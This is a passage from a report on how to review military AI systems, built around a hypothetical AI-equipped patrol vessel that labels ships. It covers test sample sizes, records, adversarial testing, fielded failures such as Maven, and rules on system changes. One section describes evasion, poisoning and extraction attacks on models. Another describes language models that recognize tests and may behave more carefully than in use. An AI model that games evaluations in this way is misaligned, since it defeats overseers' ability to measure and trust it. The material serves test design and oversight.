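Each remedy has a drawback. Retraining on squid boats can make the system less accurate on other types of vessel, so testers have to measure all of them again. An enemy who learned about the "unclear" rule could hang lamps on a warship to get it labeled "unclear". Keeping the vessel off the squid grounds is safest for fishing crews, but commanders would have to accept a gap in the patrol area.

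### The records that make later checking possible

B-4 calls for records that allow a later check and for an accountable person within the development organization, a term the ministry takes to include companies. For the patrol vessel, seven kinds of record would cover this.

| Record | What it contains for the patrol vessel | What it lets someone find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Place, date, camera and supplier for each picture | Whether squid boats at night were missing |
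| Labeling rules | Written definitions, difficult cases, and the names of those who decided them | Whether a hospital ship counted as a warship |
| Model version | A unique number and a digital fingerprint of the file | Whether the model on board is the one that passed the tests |
| Training settings | Code, software versions, and the data used in each run | Whether another team could repeat the training |
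| Test results | Every run, including failures, by vessel type and condition | When the office first knew about the 4% |
| Known limits | Conditions and vessel types on which the model does badly | Whether operators received a warning |
| Accountable persons | One named person in the ministry and one at the contractor, with successors | Who has to answer |

Successors matter because people change jobs during long projects. The contract has to list these records because some companies are reluctant to disclose them.

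Many military systems build on foundation models, which are large models that private companies have trained for many purposes. The contractor may never have seen the data used to train such a model, so the training data record may be impossible to complete. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data. A reviewer who can't insist on that access should at least record the base model's name and version and state that its training data are unknown.

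The Pentagon now requires similar records for ordinary software. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, teams that use AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The patrol vessel's contractor probably uses AI to write code too, so its records should cover those models as well as the one that labels ships.

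The ministry's appendix suggests two standard documents and points to templates for both from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A **data card** describes what a dataset contains, how it was made, what it is suitable for, and which biases users should expect. A **model card** describes a model's purpose, performance, training data and ethical considerations. Manning's *Responsible AI tools* compares it to a product data sheet.

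For the patrol vessel, the data card should contain the count of vessels by type and condition, and the model card should contain the table with the 4% figure. Operators could then find out what the model does badly by reading two pages.

But cards are summaries written by the developer. A contractor can fill in every field of a model card truthfully and still give only the 1%. Rerunning a test also requires the stored pictures, code and model file, which a card can't replace. Reviewers can test the records by picking one wrong label from an early trial and asking the project office to trace it to the model version, the training pictures of similar boats and the rule used to label them. If that takes weeks, an investigation after a real attack would be no faster.

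### What explanation tools can establish

For B-4, the ministry also lists InterpretML and Explainer Dashboard, two open-source tools that show which inputs influenced a model's output. InterpretML can also build models that people can read directly. This works best with a few named inputs, such as a ship's length and speed, and less well with camera images, which have millions of pixels that individually mean little.

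For pictures, explanation methods mark the areas that changed the score. In the German example, a harpoon gun raised a classifier's military score for a whaling ship. These marks are useful evidence about one picture and one model. If they fall on the racks of lamps, engineers can cover the lamps in other pictures and see whether the labels change. If they fall on the sky, the model has probably learned to rely on the wrong feature.

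An explanation doesn't establish how often the model is wrong, and a sensible explanation for one ship doesn't show that the model will use sensible cues for the next. Most explanation methods only approximate what the model does, and two of them can disagree about the same picture. According to SIPRI, some technical experts consider it impossible to audit and interpret machine learning systems sufficiently.

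Even if they are right, reviewers can count errors by vessel type without insight into the model. Explanations are better used to decide what to test next. A project office that offers them as its main evidence under B-4 has not made its system verifiable.

### The American tools in the appendix

The appendix takes its tools from the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) published in November 2023, and lists three for B-3. In describing one of them, the Ministry of Defense explains fairness as not discriminating by race, gender or age. Those categories are relevant to a robot that watches people but not to a model that sorts ships.

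Of these tools, **FairML** transfers worst to defense systems. It estimates how much a model depends on each of its inputs, such as a person's race, and its developer had credit, insurance and employment decisions in mind. It needs a table with named columns, so it can't examine a model that works from pictures. The *FairML* page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, still marks it as a pre-release that may be unstable. Its code last changed in May 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects.

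**Fairness Indicators** transfers best. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* explains that the tool calculates error rates for groups and works for classifiers with two or more classes. The groups can be races or sexes, but they can also be squid boats, harbors or thermal cameras if testers have labeled the pictures. One example in Google's *Fairness Indicators* (2019) uses a face-detection model, so the tool is not limited to tables. TensorFlow labels it a beta version, but Ecosyste.ms shows that developers were still changing its code in April 2025.

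With the What-If Tool, users can change one example and see how the prediction changes, or compare groups, without writing code (Google, *The What-If Tool*). Both methods apply to ships. But the current version dates from October 2021, according to RepositoryStats, and PyPI's *witwidget* still listed it as the newest in November 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool committers* shows no changes in the year to July 2025.

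Old software may not run with current models, and its security holes may go unpatched, which matters on a classified network. But the arithmetic is still valid, and a project office can find the 4% with good labels and a spreadsheet.

The US Department of Defense's *RAI Tools List* contains about 70 tools, mostly as illustrations, with a warning that inclusion is not approval. The department's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* describes the toolkit as voluntary and without legal authority. In September 2025, that guide still listed a risk framework as future work, although it had been due in the third quarter of 2024.

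The more valuable part of the toolkit is its questions for each stage of a project. Some are labeled "gate", which means that a team should resolve them before moving on. The Japanese appendix includes the tools but not the gates. A project office could still adopt one, such as requiring a complete count of vessels by type and condition before anyone approves the design.

Improvements from Washington look uncertain. The toolkit was supposed to grow out of 64 planned efforts on responsible AI, but 29 were incomplete in April 2026, according to a report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, covered in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. In the report's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their requirements were not aligned with the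 Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

The policy behind the toolkit has also changed. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) found that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 doesn't mention ethical use. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract rules for "unbiased AI", but MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that these concern the truthfulness and ideological neutrality of language models. A Japanese reviewer should therefore not accept the word "unbiased" in an American supplier's documents as an answer to B-3.

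The ministry can keep using the toolkit's questions, but it should store a tested copy of every tool with the project's records rather than depend on someone else to maintain the tools. Otherwise a reviewer in 2030 may be unable to rerun a test from 2027.

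## Before testing begins: how much evidence is enough

At the third milestone, the contractor has a prototype and the project office has a plan for testing it. Reviewers judge the plan because it limits what the test results can show. If the plan calls for only 100 pictures of civilian ships in fog, the test can't show that the hypothetical patrol vessel's false-warship rate in fog is 1% or less, even if its model labels all 100 correctly.

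The question of how much evidence is enough falls mostly under B-5 (reliability and validity). None of the five questions in B-5 covers how many tests a project needs, so the project office has to work that out from its own criterion.

### What to measure

One B-5 question is whether testers use a variety of metrics. The Ministry of Defense lists nine measures in the appendix, from guidance by CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office.

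| Measure | What it covers | Example for the patrol vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the output is right | False-warship rate, and the share of warships missed |
| Bias | Skewed training data | Error rates by type of vessel |
| Representativeness | Whether training data resemble real operations | Share of pictures from the patrol area, by season |
| Uncertainty | How far to trust an output | How often labels with 90% confidence are right |
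| Robustness | Resistance to noise and attack | Extra errors with spray on the lens |
| Resilience | Recovery after a failure | Time until labels are reliable after a camera restarts |
| Latency | Processing speed | Seconds from picture to label on the vessel's own computer |
| Explainability | Whether people can follow the output | Whether the areas that drove a label lie on the ship |
| Drift | Change in the data or the model | Difference between this season's pictures and the training pictures |

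Contractors can report a model's correctness in several ways. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. If 200 civilian vessels and one warship pass the patrol vessel in a harbor, a model that calls everything civilian is 99.5% accurate but useless for finding warships. Recall is the share of real warships that the model finds. Precision is the share of its "warship" labels that are correct.

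Precision depends on the mix of ships in the test. Suppose a model finds every warship and mistakes 1% of civilian vessels for warships. Its precision is about 99% in a test with 100 warships and 100 civilian vessels, but only one third in a harbor with 200 civilian vessels for every warship.

The US Department of Defense warns in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that precision and recall both ignore true negatives. On the patrol vessel, these are the civilian ships that the model correctly leaves unmarked, the ships the criterion exists to protect. Reviewers should therefore ask for the four raw counts (warships found, warships missed, civilian ships wrongly marked, and civilian ships correctly left unmarked) and calculate the rates themselves.

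The model's confidence scores also need checking. If the model gives 200 labels with about 90% confidence, roughly 180 should be right. If only 120 are, the confidence shown to the operator is too high, and a rule that reports "unclear" below 90% won't catch the errors.

The project office should measure speed and correctness in the same run, because latency means little on its own. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in a 2025 US Air Force exercise, AI tools drew up ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to draw up three. But not all of the AI's plans would have worked. A contractor can also cut latency by installing a smaller, less accurate model.

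### Where the 299 comes from

The patrol vessel's criterion is a false-warship rate of at most 1%, shown with 95% confidence in each of four operating conditions.

Call the model's true false-warship rate p. It labels a civilian vessel correctly with probability 1 − p. If the test cases are independent of each other, it gets through n of them without an error with probability (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, a model above the limit may have at most a 5% chance of passing, and one barely above 1% is the hardest to catch, so the calculation uses p = 0.01:

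0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The project office needs 299 civilian vessels in each of the four conditions, or 1,196 in all, and the model must get every one right. The number needed per condition is roughly three divided by the limit, so a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases. At 99% confidence, the office would need 459 cases per condition instead of 299.

This test protects civilians well but often rejects good models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, ten times better than required, passes one condition with probability 0.999^299, or 74%. It passes all four with probability 0.999^1,196, or about 30%, so the ministry would send it back about 70% of the time.

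Allowing one error fixes much of this but requires more test cases. If p is the chance of an error in each case, the chance of at most one error in n cases is (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). With p = 0.01, this chance first falls below 5% at 473 cases.

| Errors allowed per condition | Cases per condition | Cases in all | Model with a true rate of 0.1% passes all four | Model with a true rate of 0.5% passes all four |
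|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,196 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 473 | 1,892 | 71% | 1% |
| 2 | 628 | 2,512 | 90% | 2% |

All three rules give a model at the limit the same 5% chance of passing in each condition. Testing more cases is fairer to the contractor and wastes fewer months, because a good model is less likely to fail by bad luck. The contractor should see the last column early, because a model at half the permitted rate meets the requirement but will almost certainly fail the test. Engineers therefore have to aim for a rate closer to 0.1%.

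The project office must choose its rule before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 299 cases without an error, gets one error, and then decides to continue to 473 cases under a rule that allows one error. A model with a true error rate of 1% now has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the contractor can instead repeat the 299-case test with new pictures until the model passes, the same model has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. Reviewers should ask how many attempts the plan allows and make sure the office will report the failed ones.

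The number of test cases also grows if the 1% limit applies to each type of vessel separately, so that a good average can't conceal a high error rate on squid boats. Four vessel types in four conditions make 16 combinations, which require 4,784 cases in total. If no errors are allowed, a model with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass all of them less than 1% of the time.

A compromise is to keep the 1% limit for each condition and set a looser one, such as 3%, for each type within it. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3% takes 99 cases without an error, or 1,584 across the 16 combinations, and many of these can also count toward the 1% tests. A model that errs on 4% of squid boats would handle 99 cases without an error only about 2% of the time. Fishing crews might reasonably object to the looser limit, so the lawyers should approve it too.

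### Twenty pictures from one voyage

The formula assumes that each test case adds new information, but pictures from the same voyage have the same haze and camera settings, and often show the same trawlers. If the model gets one wrong, it will probably get others wrong too.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation between results from the same group. At zero, pictures from one voyage are no more alike than pictures from different voyages. At one, they all give the same result. With m pictures per voyage and a correlation r, the number of pictures has to be divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r to find out how many independent cases they are worth. For 20 pictures per voyage and a correlation of 0.2:

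299 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 299 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 62

The project office would have 299 pictures from 15 voyages, but they would provide only about as much evidence as 62 independent pictures. Finding no errors in 62 independent pictures would show only that the error rate is below about 4.7%.

Taking more pictures on the same voyages adds little evidence. At a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of pictures from one voyage provides no more evidence than five independent cases. To reach the equivalent of 299 independent cases, the office would need about 72 voyages with 20 pictures each, or 1,440 pictures per condition.

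The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. Nobody knows the real value before the test, although a small pilot can give a rough estimate. The formula is also only approximate when errors are this rare. The safest plan uses one picture per vessel and spreads the vessels over as many voyages as possible. Even then, a ferry that crosses the bay every day could turn up in dozens of recordings. Reviewers can find most of these problems by asking how many different ships and voyages the pictures come from.

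### From stored pictures to the sea

Under CDAO's approach, which the Department of Defense summarizes in the guidebook, testers examine the model on its own, then inside the system, and finally in realistic missions. Alongside these stages, they test how people work with it. At each stage, the tests become more realistic and each case costs more.

For the patrol vessel, most of the 1,196 cases have to come from stored pictures. At 50 civilian vessels a month, the figure assumed earlier for wartime patrols, one patrol vessel would need two years to encounter 1,196 of them, even if every condition came up equally often.

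Stored pictures are useful evidence only if the developers haven't already used them. The Pentagon's manual for operational tests, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one, adjust it with another, and share a third with the testers. The testers keep the fourth, an independent set that has no cases in common with the others and includes examples unlike the training data. A "trusted agent" helps maintain the test data.

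The Japanese guideline has no such rule, so reviewers should ask who will hold the pictures for the final test. The Maritime Self-Defense Force (Japan's navy) would be a better choice than the contractor.

The independent pictures also have to differ from the training pictures by the right amount. The model can pass without showing that it can handle anything new if the two sets are nearly the same, and testers learn little from its failure if they are very different. The Department of Defense says that ways to measure this similarity are still being researched, and it expects that experts will often have to judge it. For the patrol vessel, an expert could check whether the test includes other ships, other months and another camera of the same model.

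**Integration.** CDAO wants testers to wait until the model has finished its own tests and the rest of the system is stable, and then to connect the parts step by step. Connecting them can cause faults that no part had alone. For example, the contractor may have compressed the model to fit the vessel's computer. In the manual, the Department of Defense tells testers to consider the effects of compression. A compressed model is in practice a different model, so testers should run the 1,196 cases on the model file that will be deployed, on the computer that will run it.

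Integration also covers another B-5 question, whether AI can be applied without making the connected equipment less reliable. Testers could feed the missile controls late, missing and contradictory labels and check whether anything unlocks that shouldn't.

In the guideline, the Ministry of Defense recommends a cycle in which units operate a prototype experimentally, evaluate it and pass the results back for improvement. A trial at sea can't supply hundreds of cases per condition, so it shouldn't try to prove the 1% again. It can show whether the stored pictures were realistic. If the model's confidence is much lower at sea than it was on stored pictures of similar ships, the stored pictures were too easy in some way.

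The patrol vessel also steers itself, so its testers need a plan for testing its navigation. The Pentagon issued a separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) for such systems.

### What simulation can and can't replace

A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation, such as a ferry beside a warship in thick fog, a thousand times without endangering anyone. The Defense Science Board, quoted in the Department of Defense guidebook, proposed running thousands of simulated cases and then checking the extreme ones in the real world.

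A simulated ship has only the features that somebody thought to include, but machine learning models can react to details that people consider irrelevant, such as the texture of the water or the noise of a particular sensor. If 299 simulated pictures in fog produce no errors, the project office has shown an error rate of at most 1% in simulated fog. It needs separate evidence that the rate also holds in real fog.

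It is more efficient to get that evidence by photographing a real ship in fog, rebuilding the scene in the simulator, and comparing the model's confidence in the two pictures than by counting errors. Every pair gives some information about the simulator, even when both labels are right. With error counts, a hundred real pictures without an error show only that the real error rate is below about 3%, and a project office that could collect 299 real pictures wouldn't need the simulator.

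According to the February 2025 guidebook, CDAO considered simulations not yet ready for testing AI in realistic missions. Simulators have probably improved since then, but another of the guidebook's cautions applies however good they are. Nobody can validate a simulation where no live data exist and the system's behavior may change abruptly. Simulated cases of this kind are useful for finding failures but are weak evidence that there are none. The test report should list them separately from real cases, so that reviewers never see a single total of "1,196 cases" that is mostly synthetic.

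Simulation works much better for the parts that people wrote by hand. The lock that keeps the missiles off outside the patrol area follows a few explicit rules, and engineers can test it in far more situations than they can test the model. They may even be able to use formal methods to prove mathematically that no combination of inputs opens the lock outside that area. According to the Department of Defense, formal methods give more confidence than testing wherever they apply.

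The European Defence Agency recommends managing a transition toward more "runtime assurance", meaning checks that work while the system operates. Such checks are a good way to reduce the statistical evidence needed from testing, because a hazard that a proven lock prevents doesn't depend on the model's error rate. But the proof covers only the lock's logic. If the satellite receiver gives the wrong position, the lock will apply its rules correctly but in the wrong place.

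### When the field disagreed with the test

In December 2021 a US Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental target-recognition program that did well with data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its own confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

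The program's confidence was 90% and its accuracy was 25%, though people sometimes retell this as a drop in accuracy from 90% to 25%. The article gives no accuracy for the easier conditions. It also calls the change a subtle tweak, which seems an understatement, since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed. Simpson blamed the training data. The article doesn't give the number of trials, so the 25% is only a rough figure. The gap between confidence and accuracy is still large enough to matter, and it is the reason to test both under conditions the developers didn't train for.

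Project Maven is better documented. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and it grew into a targeting system. According to a summary on Nordot, Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling to 30% in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, gives the same 84% and 60% figures but applies them to objects in general, and adds that most of the training data came from deserts.

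Neither summary gives the number of test pictures or shows whether a false alarm counted as an error, so the figures can't be compared with a false-warship rate. A system could find only 30% of tanks in snow and still rarely mistake a tractor for a tank.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, gave The Wire China a fuller account in 2026. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green. In Ukraine they couldn't recognize objects in snow or distinguish intact tanks from those without turrets, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite pictures and had the vendors retrain the models, which took time.

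The 30% accuracy in snow describes models that the Pentagon has presumably replaced, so it would be unfair to quote it as Maven's accuracy today. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, notes that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, but that its use later spread throughout the US military. The US agency that analyzes satellite imagery has begun to accredit AI models against formal criteria, and one of the first two accredited models came from its own Maven program, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*.

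Ships are still difficult to recognize. The Americans began a large effort in 2023 to collect pictures of Chinese vessels and have since demonstrated a model that recognizes a Chinese destroyer, but Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was lower than anyone would want. On boats with a single camera, one drop of sea spray could interfere with tracking. Those boats are the closest precedent for the patrol vessel, so its plan should include tests with a wet lens and with one camera switched off.

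A test can also measure the wrong thing. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts that the attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they had been driving home from work at an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim.

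A detection test would score this as a success because there was a vehicle, but the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters. For the patrol vessel, the field trial should record whether each label was right, what the operator concluded from it, and why.

Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which rose after Maven was introduced. But the number of strikes Maven assisted is classified, so this comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of a more intense campaign.

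### Deception and tampering

A 1% error rate is an average over the ships that the patrol vessel happens to meet. An enemy will look for the kinds of cases the system gets wrong and try to create them. If someone finds a way to make a warship look like a ferry every time, the error rate for that ship is 100%, and no number of ordinary test cases would have revealed it. Testing against an opponent therefore needs its own plan.

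The Department of Defense requires its testers to cover several kinds of attack on AI in the manual:

- **Evasion** changes what the model sees, through disguise or manipulated signals.
- **Poisoning** corrupts the data from which the model learns.
- **Extraction** uses repeated queries to draw sensitive information out of a model.

Testers start with a threat model, a list of who might attack the system and what access they would have. For example, a fishing boat's owner can repaint a hull, while a supplier's employee might be able to change training labels, which is more dangerous and harder to notice. The testers try each attack under controlled conditions and record how often it works.

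The Japanese appendix lists two aids for this, a Microsoft guide to threat modeling and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that generates attacks and calculates their success rates. The library mostly works on digital data. A change that fools the model in an image file may fail on a real hull seen through haze, and a crude physical disguise that no software suggested may succeed. Trials with real objects at sea should therefore check whether the attacks that worked digitally still work, and whether others succeed that the software missed.

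Some robustness tests don't require anyone to know the right answer. In metamorphic testing, testers change a picture in a way that shouldn't matter, such as darkening it slightly or tilting the horizon, and check that the model's label stays the same. This lets the project office use thousands of recordings that nobody has labeled. A model that gives the same wrong label before and after the change will pass, so these tests add to the 299 cases per condition but don't replace any of them.

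To look for poisoned training data, testers can train a second model on data from another source and examine the pictures for which the two models give different results. They should also try to load an altered model file onto the vessel and check that the vessel does not start with it.

When a system resists every attack in the plan, the testers know only that those attacks failed at that level of effort. An opponent may have more time and better ideas. External experts are most useful here because the people who designed the defenses tend to test the attacks they had in mind.

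### Models that recognize a test

All the calculations above assume that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. For an image classifier, this depends mostly on whether the test pictures are realistic, since the classifier cannot recognize that it is being tested. The assumption is less safe for a language model, which may recognize a test and behave differently.

Some language models voice the suspicion that they are being tested. That doesn't prove that they behave any differently, but it weakens the statistics.

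If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the test measures p for the careful version, and p in operations could be higher. Adding cases doesn't help, because even 10,000 would only measure the careful version more precisely.

The patrol vessel could be affected even though an image classifier labels the ships, because the contractor might add a language model that summarizes radio traffic for the operator or drafts the reasons for proposing a target. Japan's planned system for helping commanders select targets might also use one.

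Official test methods lag behind generative AI, the category that includes language models. The Department of Defense excluded generative AI from its December 2024 manual until test procedures for it mature. In 2025, the European Defence Agency recommended that Europe develop a standardized way to evaluate general-purpose AI in defense.

Until such methods exist, reviewers can ask the project office to make tests look like ordinary work. It could replay complete recordings from exercises, including uneventful hours and garbled messages, instead of short invented scenarios. It could also insert known cases into routine operation during the field trial and compare the results with those from the laboratory. A clear difference would be a warning that the model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Even if there is no difference, the model may have recognized the cases as tests in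 both settings.

The system's design can also make the amount of test evidence less important. If a language model on the patrol vessel can only write summaries, and the operator always sees the original picture and messages, a model that behaves worse in use than in tests can mislead the operator but can't release a missile. Reviewers should be much more reluctant to accept test results as the main evidence when a language model's output goes straight to the weapon controls.

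## After a change: when the review must be repeated

Reviewers approve one version of a system for one purpose and one set of conditions. The hypothetical patrol vessel could stay in service for decades. In that time, its developers will retrain the model and replace discontinued cameras, and commanders will send it to new waters. At some point, the vessel and its use will no longer match what the reviewers approved.

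Even a prototype changes between milestones, as units try it out and developers improve it. The model that is ready for operational use may be several versions newer than the one in the test report. The guideline does not list any changes that would require a new review. The ministry could treat a major update as an extra milestone, but only until research and development ends.

After a change, reviewers can work out which evidence depended on the thing that changed, rather than repeat the whole review. Repeating it every time would be wasteful and discourage units from fixing faults. An assurance case helps with this work because it links each claim to its evidence.

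### What each change undoes

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to produce again |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Hazard list, legal limits, tests of locks that work without the model | Error rates in every condition and for every vessel type, confidence scores, speed, resistance to deception, a short operator trial |
| New camera | Operator roles, tests of the missile and the radio link | Everything that testers measured on pictures |
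| New weapon | Tests of the labels | Legal review of the weapon, time to abort, area that must be clear of civilian boats |
| New region or opponent | Speed, locks, error rates for vessel types that also sail there | Tests on new vessel types, weather and disguises |
| New use by the unit | Tests of the model, if it meets the same ships | Operator trials, and the legal review if the purpose changed |
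| New law or policy | All measurements | The legal judgment, and any test whose limit moved |

Automatic tests of the missile locks take very little effort to run, so engineers should rerun them after every update, including updates that supposedly don't affect the locks.

Retraining can shift the model's errors from one type of vessel to another. After a season with the old model, operators know that it tends to mislabel squid boats as warships at night, and they check those labels carefully. If the new model mislabels car carriers instead, operators will still be checking for squid boats and may miss the new errors.

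A new weapon doesn't affect the quality of the labels, but it can leave the operator too little time to abort. The missile in the earlier example took 40 seconds to cover 10 kilometers. A missile that flies at 800 meters per second takes 12.5 seconds, so an operator who needs 20 seconds to notice a mistake can no longer call off the attack at that range. Checking only that the new missile fits the launcher and works with the lock would miss this problem.

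The project office can use the old test results to calculate whether an AI-equipped vessel would exceed its 1% error limit in a new region, without sending it there. The office weights the error rate for each type of vessel by that type's share of the traffic in the new waters. The calculation works only for types that the testers covered, and it doesn't account for a new opponent's disguises.

A change in how a system is used is the hardest to notice because it requires no engineering work. Suppose a unit is short of staff and gives each operator four patrol vessels instead of one. The software is identical, but operators rejected 90% of its wrong proposals in trials with one vessel each, and that rate may not hold with four. Units need a short list of assumptions such as one vessel per operator, and a duty to report when they want to depart from any of them.

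After a change in the law, the measurements are still valid, but lawyers must decide again whether the results are good enough. If they cut the limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, the office needs 598 error-free cases in each condition instead of 299. The earlier cases count toward the total if the model has not changed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

People can also wrongly judge that a change doesn't matter. The flight software in this case used no machine learning, but the safety assessment went out of date in a way that could happen with any weapon.

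Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain high-speed maneuvers. The original design relied on both the wing's angle to the airflow and the g-force, and it could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. One faulty sensor could now repeatedly set off a much stronger movement.

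The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration certification documents describing the change to MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after wrong readings from a single sensor had set off MCAS. The crashes killed 346 people.

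An FAA spokesman told The New York Times in 2019 that the change had not triggered a new safety assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, which the agency took to be high-speed cruise. So someone had considered the change's importance, but judged it by the dangers of the old design. The patrol vessel's project office would make the same mistake if it approved a faster missile because it considered wrong labels the main hazard.

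A short change record would make this less likely. It would list what changed, which claims in the assurance case relied on the old version, and who decided that a new review was unnecessary. One person who knows the whole system should sign it, because at the FAA some people knew about the change, but the people who needed to know did not.

### The question that is missing from the Japanese list

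Japan's Ministry of Defense (防衛省) came close to including retraining in its criteria. In the notes it added to its appendix, one B-5 question covers the effects of retraining during operation, but the table that reviewers use leaves this out.

According to the notes, the ministry based this question and a related one on American guidance for operational tests and systems integration. It may have shortened the question because the guideline does not extend beyond development, or it may have overlooked the mismatch.

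Reviewers can raise the subject without the longer version, because the definition of B-5 calls for acceptable performance over the whole life cycle, including the years after fielding. At design approval, they could ask who may retrain the model and on what data, who tests the result, and how a unit restores the old version if the new one is worse.

Japan has also endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI. Under the declaration, states should ensure that systems that learn by themselves or receive continuous updates don't lose critical safety features, for example by monitoring the systems.

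### Directive 3000.09

American rules on changes are more specific. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what a person decides. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator can step in and stop it, but the directive then calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

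Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are involved both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
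|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown it, including training and the operator's controls |
| Tests | Plans exist | Results under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Later changes | No separate check | Monitoring is in place, and engineers can reprogram the system quickly |

An American lawyer therefore gets a second look when test results exist, which the Japanese guideline doesn't provide for.

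The patrol vessel would not need these senior approvals, because its operator selects every target, but it would still need the tests and the legal review. If an update from the contractor added a mode in which the vessel attacked warships without the operator selecting them, the vessel would become autonomous and need both approvals. A mode that only shot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision would not need them, because the department exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against objects. Commanders may not use a weapon outside these exemptions on their own authority.

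A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new one if it differs so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. This list covers most of the changes in the table above, but not changes to the operator's work, such as giving each operator four vessels instead of one. The department doesn't define "substantially", although a working group of government staff can advise on whether a system needs the review.

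After the first operational tests, the department wants any further change, even a small one, tested to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers also look at operating states, which on the patrol vessel could be "tracking a ship" or "missiles unlocked". Each new or altered state needs additional tests, and changing the allowed transitions between states may mean testing the whole system again. This retesting should catch an update that lets the vessel go from tracking to unlocked without approval.

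The American directive may not catch an ordinary retraining. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) interprets it as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a system's operating state. But a retrained classifier can keep the same operating states and working locks while mistaking other ships for warships three times as often. If Japan borrowed the American wording, it should count error rates among the critical safety features.

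Repeating the review depends on somebody noticing the change. The Defense Department requires the owners of a weapon to monitor it for changes that call for new tests. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

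The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, which still listed that version as current in March 2026. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). As of early December, no revised text appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have issued one quietly. The Pentagon must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

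The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without official knowledge and approval. Other defense ministries could copy this rule. Without it, a supplier could invalidate a weapon's approval by updating its model remotely. The contract for the patrol vessel should forbid updates made without official approval.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts pressure on Directive 3000.09 without repealing it. The strategy calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test each version. It also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is department policy, not law, but it gives the power to waive senior review to the deputy secretary of defense, in cases of urgent military need, so it is unclear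 how far the board could go. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each such waiver within 30 days, with its reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

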